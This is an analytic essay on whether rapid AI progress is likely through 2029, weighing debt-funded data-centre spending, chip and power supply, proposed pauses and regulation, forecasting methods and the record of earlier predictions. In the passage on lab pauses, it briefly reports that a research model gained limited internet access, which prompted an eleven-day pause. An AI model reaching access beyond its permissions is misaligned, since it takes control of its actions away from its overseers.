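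S&P's researchers say this boom differs from the internet bubble of the late 1990s because companies have paid for it with their own cash rather than debt, but their forecasts suggest that this difference is shrinking. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for the build-out, about five times the 2023 total. The Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion more in leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts.

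Lenders may therefore struggle to judge how much risk they are taking. An S&P credit analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) warned that the largest cloud companies may be more exposed to AI debt than public information shows. Pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of the debt, so disappointing demand for AI could hurt investors well outside the technology industry and make them less willing to lend.

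The cash shortage may be temporary. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the big cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and be positive again by 2029. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion, so they can support far more debt. Lenders still charge American companies with good credit ratings less than 0.8 percentage points above the government's borrowing rate. Brill manages bonds for the investment company Invesco, whose funds may own some of this debt, but he also reports that investors have begun to ask for more protection and that Oracle has had to pay more to borrow.

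The nine companies in TrendForce's forecast will spend about $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027 together. If what they buy lasts six years and investors want a 10 percent return, it has to earn roughly $560 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $108 billion a year, before subtracting those costs. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the same data centres also serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, and the buildings last much longer than six years. But AI revenue still has to grow several-fold in the next few years to cover this spending, and OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn.

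The internet's growth after the dot-com crash is a fairly encouraging precedent. The Nasdaq stock index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and the telecommunications company WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Yet the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year. The fibre-optic cables of bankrupt companies stayed in the ground, and new owners could use them at a fraction of the original cost. YouTube appeared in 2005 and Amazon's cloud business a year later.

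AI would get some of the same benefit, since a bankrupt company's chips would still work and their price would fall. But an AI chip is out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. The web also had years of spare capacity to grow into as it became far more useful after 2000, whereas progress at the AI frontier has so far depended on ever larger amounts of compute.

Even a severe crash would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Suppose the computing power of chips sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually, then halved and stayed at that level. If old chips kept running, total computing power would still grow by 30 percent in the first year and 23 percent in the second. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule to convert this slower growth into doubling times for time horizons. It assumes that the leading laboratories keep a constant share of the world's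 chips and that time horizons double every 3.6 months until the crash.

| Chip sales halve at the start of | Average doubling time to the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | about 14 months |
| July 2027 | about 9 months |
| January 2028 | about 7 months |

A crash within the next year or so could therefore make the proposition false, but one in the second half of 2028 would come too late to do so. An early crash might slow progress less if AI did much more of the research than the rule allows for, or if the leading laboratories increased their share of the world's chips, most of which other companies now use. The laboratories could increase their share only if they still had money. Anthropic has an operating loss and large spending commitments, so it needs investors' confidence, and a crash might therefore affect the leading laboratories more than the rest of the industry.

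Chipmakers depend on the finances of data centre builders, even though they rely less on debt themselves. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) describes a study of ten large American technology companies, which found that chipmakers pay for their expansion from their own funds while data centre builders increasingly borrow. The chipmakers have those funds largely because the builders keep buying chips.

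### Chips, memory and electricity

A hardware shortage would limit the size of the largest training runs. Researchers would also run fewer experiments, and developers would have less compute for generating training data through reinforcement learning. A disruption to the chip supply could therefore slow work on all three inputs.

The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, but they rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC, to make the most advanced ones, and most of TSMC's leading factories are in Taiwan. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML, the only producer. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A shortage at these shared suppliers could delay a dozen competing AI laboratories at the same time.

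How long a disruption lasts matters more than how dramatic it looks. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, but TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours. A blockade or a war could stop deliveries for years, since a new advanced chip factory typically takes several years to build and bring to full production. TSMC's plant in Arizona would help, but it could not replace the factories in Taiwan before 2029. Existing chips would keep running, so the result would be close to the case in which compute stops growing. If that happened in 2027, the proposition would probably fail unless software progressed very fast without new hardware.

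Memory shortages are less drastic, and companies have already faced them. TrendForce named memory as one reason for the rising price of AI servers. Memory makers need years to add factories, but AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops in the meantime. So far the shortage has made computing more expensive without stopping its growth. Companies can also get more work out of each chip, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, although they can't make the same improvement twice.

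Electricity takes longer to add than chips. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. New power lines and grid connections often take years. Some companies have put gas turbines beside their data centres instead of waiting, but turbines are scarce. In 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, expected that by the end of the year it would have sold all the turbines it could make through 2028.

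Local residents can also delay construction. They object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks their campaigns, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. Many of those developers could try another county or state, so the figures don't measure lost capacity. A six-month delay at one site has little effect on an industry that builds in many places. Slowing all AI work at once would take something broader, such as a state or national ban or a change in electricity pricing that made most new sites unprofitable.

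Shortages of power and memory will probably make compute growth slower and more expensive over several years rather than stop it. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because each larger expansion takes longer to prepare. A laboratory can rent existing chips quickly, but it has to plan years ahead once it needs new data centres, power stations and eventually chip factories. A gradual slowdown is compatible with the proposition if compute keeps growing at half its present rate or better. A long conflict over Taiwan is the only supply problem that seems capable of stopping growth in most of the world at once.

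### Deliberate restraint

Chalmers thought that people's decisions were more likely than outside circumstances to prevent advanced AI, and in 2026 the people building it began to ask for restraint. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

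Laboratories can pause work voluntarily, but so far they have done so only briefly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the 2026 pace, eleven days is about a tenth of a doubling. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. These pauses show that a company can interrupt its most valuable work when it is worried enough, but they don't stop its rivals.

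In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed rules for all frontier laboratories. Laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If such models appeared twice a year and all research stopped during each 90-day wait, half of each year would be lost and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to just over seven. The real delay should be much shorter, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

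Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In The Next Web's account, they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. Such a limit could stop progress until someone could show adequate safeguards. It would also need a measure of ability that companies could not easily game. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days that this misses much of what makes models capable.

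In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a rule that outsiders could check more easily. AI companies would move chips from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI's own research) by about a year.

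That estimate looks plausible based on compute alone. Going from 64 percent to 15 percent is roughly a fourfold cut, and Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. The cap would therefore set research compute back by about a year, after which it could grow again with the company's total. The proposition would still hold after a one-year standstill in time horizons if they otherwise grew at the 2026 pace, but not if they doubled every five months. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to make AI safe. They want governments to use that year to agree on more durable rules, which might slow progress for much longer.

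Congress could require restraint, but it had not passed any of the main bills by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

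Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. By then, horizons growing at the 2026 pace would have reached the required level. The MONITOR Act could affect the proposition sooner. The proposition counts only public models, so if regulators held back strong models, measured progress would slow even while the laboratories continued to improve their internal ones.

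Political opposition makes strict rules less likely in the near term. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Foreign competition is another obstacle. The best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the best closed models, so if American companies alone stopped, Chinese developers could pass them within months. Rapid progress would then depend on how quickly those developers could advance without stronger American models to copy.

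A serious accident could quickly overcome this opposition, and rapid progress makes such an accident more likely. Unlike a shortage of power or money, restraint can therefore result from the success of AI itself. If governments act only after AI has become much more capable, their rules may come too late to prevent rapid progress. Strict rules in both the United States and China in 2027 could prevent it, and they would be easier to enforce because chip production is concentrated.

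### Shocks that affect one another

These common causes also affect one another. A war over Taiwan would cut off chips, frighten investors and probably lead governments to take control of the remaining supply. An AI accident that caused a large loss could bring new laws and a fall in investment in the same month. A financial crash, by contrast, would ease some shortages, because fewer companies would compete for memory, turbines and grid connections.

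The proposition leaves a total probability of 10 percent for everything that could make it false. Suppose four common causes each have a 5 percent chance of arriving early enough and lasting long enough to make it false. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 18.5 percent. To keep the total under 10 percent, each could have a probability of at most about 2.6 percent. If one cause tends to set off another, the total is lower for the same individual probabilities, for the reason given in the last column of the first table.

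Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and AI's history is too short to provide them. The financial risk is the hardest to put below 2.6 percent. Investment already exceeds the cash available to pay for it, revenue has to grow several-fold, and a lasting fall in spending at any time before 2028 might be enough to slow all AI work at once. Someone who gives such a fall a one-in-ten chance, and thinks AI's own research could not make up for it, has already reached the total probability allowed for all the risks before considering Taiwan, regulation or diminishing returns.

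## Forecasts of continued progress and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters who want a single probability for continued progress mostly extend a past trend, multiply the chances of separate events, or ask experts. Their answers range from under 1 percent to near certainty, partly because they ask different questions and partly because of how each method works.

### Extending the trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliably a steady past rate of improvement predicts future progress. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They used a few years of data at a time to predict later costs, then compared the predictions with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

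Their model treats progress as a random walk with drift. Each year's improvement is an average rate plus a surprise, and the surprises add up over time. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, *m* the number of years of data and *t* the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future surprises. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, and it grows with the square of time because a forecaster who has the rate wrong repeats the error every year.

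Suppose time horizons have been doubling 1.7 times a year, or about once every seven months, and that the typical surprise is 1 doubling, a figure assumed here rather than measured. The forecast for three years ahead is then 5.1 doublings. With six years of data, the variance is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, so the standard error is about 2.1 doublings. Half the trend would be 2.55 doublings, which is 1.2 standard errors below the forecast, so the chance of reaching at least that is roughly 88 percent.

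In the tests, squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for these runs lowers the 88 percent in the example to about 83 percent.

The proposition is more demanding than the example, since it requires 5.3 doublings in the 37 months after November 2026, the whole of the seven-month trend and not half of it. The answer then depends mainly on which part of the past a forecaster extends. These figures use the corrected formula:

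| Record used | Average doublings a year | Chance if the yearly surprise is 1 doubling | Chance if it is 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2026 | about 2.0 | 61% | 56% |
| Two years at the 2026 pace | about 3.3 | 94% | 78% |

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were more accurate when they used more years of data, which favours the first row. But a longer record helps most when the underlying rate stays the same, and the growth of time horizons has sped up. The second row is the better guide if the speed-up comes from AI's contribution to research and that contribution lasts, while the first is closer if reinforcement learning gave progress a one-time boost. Forecast errors were also larger for technologies that improved faster, which is a reason to take the right-hand column seriously.

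The formula assumes that future surprises will resemble those in the data, so it cannot predict a fundamental change in conditions. METR's data contain no financial crash and no war over Taiwan. Farmer and Lafond reply that their cost records do include abrupt breaks in trend, and that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is only partly reassuring, because they dropped 13 technologies whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

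### Ten steps or ten paths

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the second approach, multiplying the chances of separate events, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an essay contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They listed ten events that must happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it.

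| Required step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
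| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. The low figure for running costs has the largest effect, but raising that figure to 80 percent would still bring the product to only 2 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, so a sceptic should check whether they overlooked alternative routes or forgot that success at one step makes others more likely. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of technology, and that they adjusted for earlier successes. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war.

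The many-paths argument uses the same arithmetic but multiplies the chances of failure instead of success. If ten steps are all necessary and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6 percent. If any one of ten independent paths is enough and each has only a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is also 0.6<sup>10</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent.

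Most real questions mix the two. Suppose rapid progress needs money, with an 85 percent chance, and chips, with a 90 percent chance, and at least one of three new methods, each with an independent 50 percent chance. The result is

0.85 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 67 percent.

From the same five estimates, someone who thought all three methods were necessary would get about 10 percent, while someone who treated all five items as alternatives would get more than 99 percent. Splitting "no war" into "no war over Taiwan" and "no other war" should leave the total unchanged, but in practice it lowers the total if the analyst gives each new item a comfortable-sounding 90 percent. Both calculations are also inaccurate when the items share causes.

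People who judge such combinations by intuition make predictable mistakes. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red (a 48 percent chance) rather than one red marble from a bag that was half red (50 percent). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red (52 percent).

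Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed the experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), explaining that people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little for the number of events. People therefore overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step has to go right, and underestimate the chance that some part of a complicated system will fail.

Someone who finds each of the argument's five premises about 90 percent likely will therefore probably put the chance that all five are true above the 59 percent that multiplication gives. The same person may also underrate the chance that at least one of several threats occurs. A sceptic can likewise underrate the chance that at least one of many research methods works. People on either side can make these errors, which is a good reason to write down which events are necessary and which are alternatives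 before estimating any probabilities.

### What experts expect

Most surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will match people at everything, not how fast AI will improve over the next three years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median estimates gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A 2023 survey reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) put the even chance at 2047.

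Small changes in wording can move these dates by decades. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The second group's median was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. According to the review, experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match events.

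The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The question was whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert thought this 80 percent likely and, if it happened, expected it in 2050.

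The institute also asked about METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which bears much more directly on whether rapid AI progress is highly probable. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of 8 hours by 2030. The median superforecaster's date for reaching 8 hours was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

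Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply a sudden slowdown. The horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, which is about the pace of doubling every seven months, and then take at least three years to go from 3.4 hours to 8. At the seven-month pace, that increase would take less than nine months. The experts seem more likely to have answered the two questions separately and chosen a round, distant date for the second than to have expected progress to stall. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

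The AI Futures Project is at the other extreme. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than give up the AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

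If a forecast of this kind is correct, seven-month doublings are very likely. But Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for one. The proposition doesn't include that condition, so a successful campaign to pause AI would count against it.

These forecasts have also changed quickly. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November and stayed there in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold in November.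 The group now reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence of that speedup.

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and these forecasters explain their reasons unusually fully. But their latest change relies heavily on one assessment, and outsiders cannot see the best evidence for it. The earlier model gave less than a 4 percent chance to something its makers now believe has happened, so it was too confident, and its replacement may be too.

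Using time horizons to forecast a date for full automation adds another problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The proposition avoids this problem because it concerns only the horizon itself.

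*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, bases its case for continued progress on four drivers: larger models trained on text, reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, more time for a model to think about each question, and software that lets models carry out multi-step tasks. It expects all four to last until at least 2028. Around 2030, it argues, investment and the research workforce will no longer be able to grow at present rates, so progress will slow unless AI can sustain it. The article puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent, where AGI means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

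The year 2028 matters more than 2035 for the proposition that rapid AI progress is highly probable. It would be enough if the four drivers kept up the 2026 pace until mid-2028, but the article doesn't estimate how likely that is. It does report that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so growth in reinforcement learning has reached the limit that Redwood Research warned about in 2025.

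### Predictions that have come due

The experts in Henshall's 2023 article expected a few more years of rapid AI progress, and they were right. They didn't quantify their prediction, however, so much less progress would also have satisfied it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did give a number in the article, estimating about a 10 percent chance that a shortage of data would interrupt the growth of AI models. That didn't happen, which is consistent with his estimate but would also be consistent with an estimate of 1 percent or 40 percent.

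In a stricter test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025 with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
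| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters predicted test scores well but underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, even though their expectations for AI were unusually high. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

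In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd says he underestimated progress too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models had largely solved it by September 2026.

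Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake about hard programming problems. Their median forecast for AI accuracy at the end of 2030 was 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

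Predictions of a slowdown have fared no better so far. In 2024 many people thought progress from larger language models was fading, just before reinforcement learning produced the first strong reasoning models. Early in 2026 some forecasters expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. It now does, but METR's figure for November was a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

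Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows the risk of overcorrecting. On 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent time horizon, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she judged this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her January forecast now looks very good, since METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, although that figure comes from new tasks, so the comparison is not exact.

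Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the boldest public claims and had counted four of the five settled ones as misses by September 2026. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site selects bold predictions, its failure rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Most of the misses concern AI replacing workers, which has been harder to predict than test scores.

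This record gives moderate support to the proposition, since people who expected rapid progress on tests of software and mathematics were usually right. But nearly all these forecasts cover the same few years of the same boom. If one event, such as the success of reinforcement learning, sped up progress unexpectedly and made dozens of cautious forecasts wrong, those errors are not independent evidence.

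Forecasters who have predicted technical progress well may also be worse at predicting what could disrupt it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that AI forecasters have predicted these much less well than technical progress. In Nardo's main example, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. The main threats to rapid progress before 2030 are a fall in investment, a conflict over Taiwan and strict regulation, all of which are the kinds of events that forecasters have predicted less well.

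### Booms that ended

Few of the people who funded earlier AI booms expected them to end when they did. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, one of the project's leaders, thought practical machine translation might be three to five years away. American government agencies spent about $20 million on the problem. In 1966 an official committee, ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Most of the funding soon stopped.

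Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. But programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the British government to end most of its support for AI research. The American military's research agency, now called DARPA, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s.

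AI funding recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. In response, DARPA started a programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Its planned products included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. But expert systems proved expensive to update and unreliable outside narrow tasks. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards. Two leading researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, had warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, when investment was still rising.

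AI had funding booms from about 1956 to 1973 and from about 1980 to 1987, and a third began in about 2012. Two booms have therefore ended in 38 boom years, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the present boom has about a 15 percent chance of ending before 2030, although an ending in 2029 would come too late to matter much. This is only a rough estimate, because two endings are too few for reliable statistics.

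The present boom has better foundations than the first, which depended almost entirely on governments and had hardly any paying customers. Its methods have also improved as developers applied them to larger problems, whereas the early programs failed when scaled up. It differs less from the boom of the 1980s, when expert systems also had paying customers and saved some of them a lot of money. Companies stopped buying these systems because they did not become reliable enough for the wider uses that investors had already paid for.
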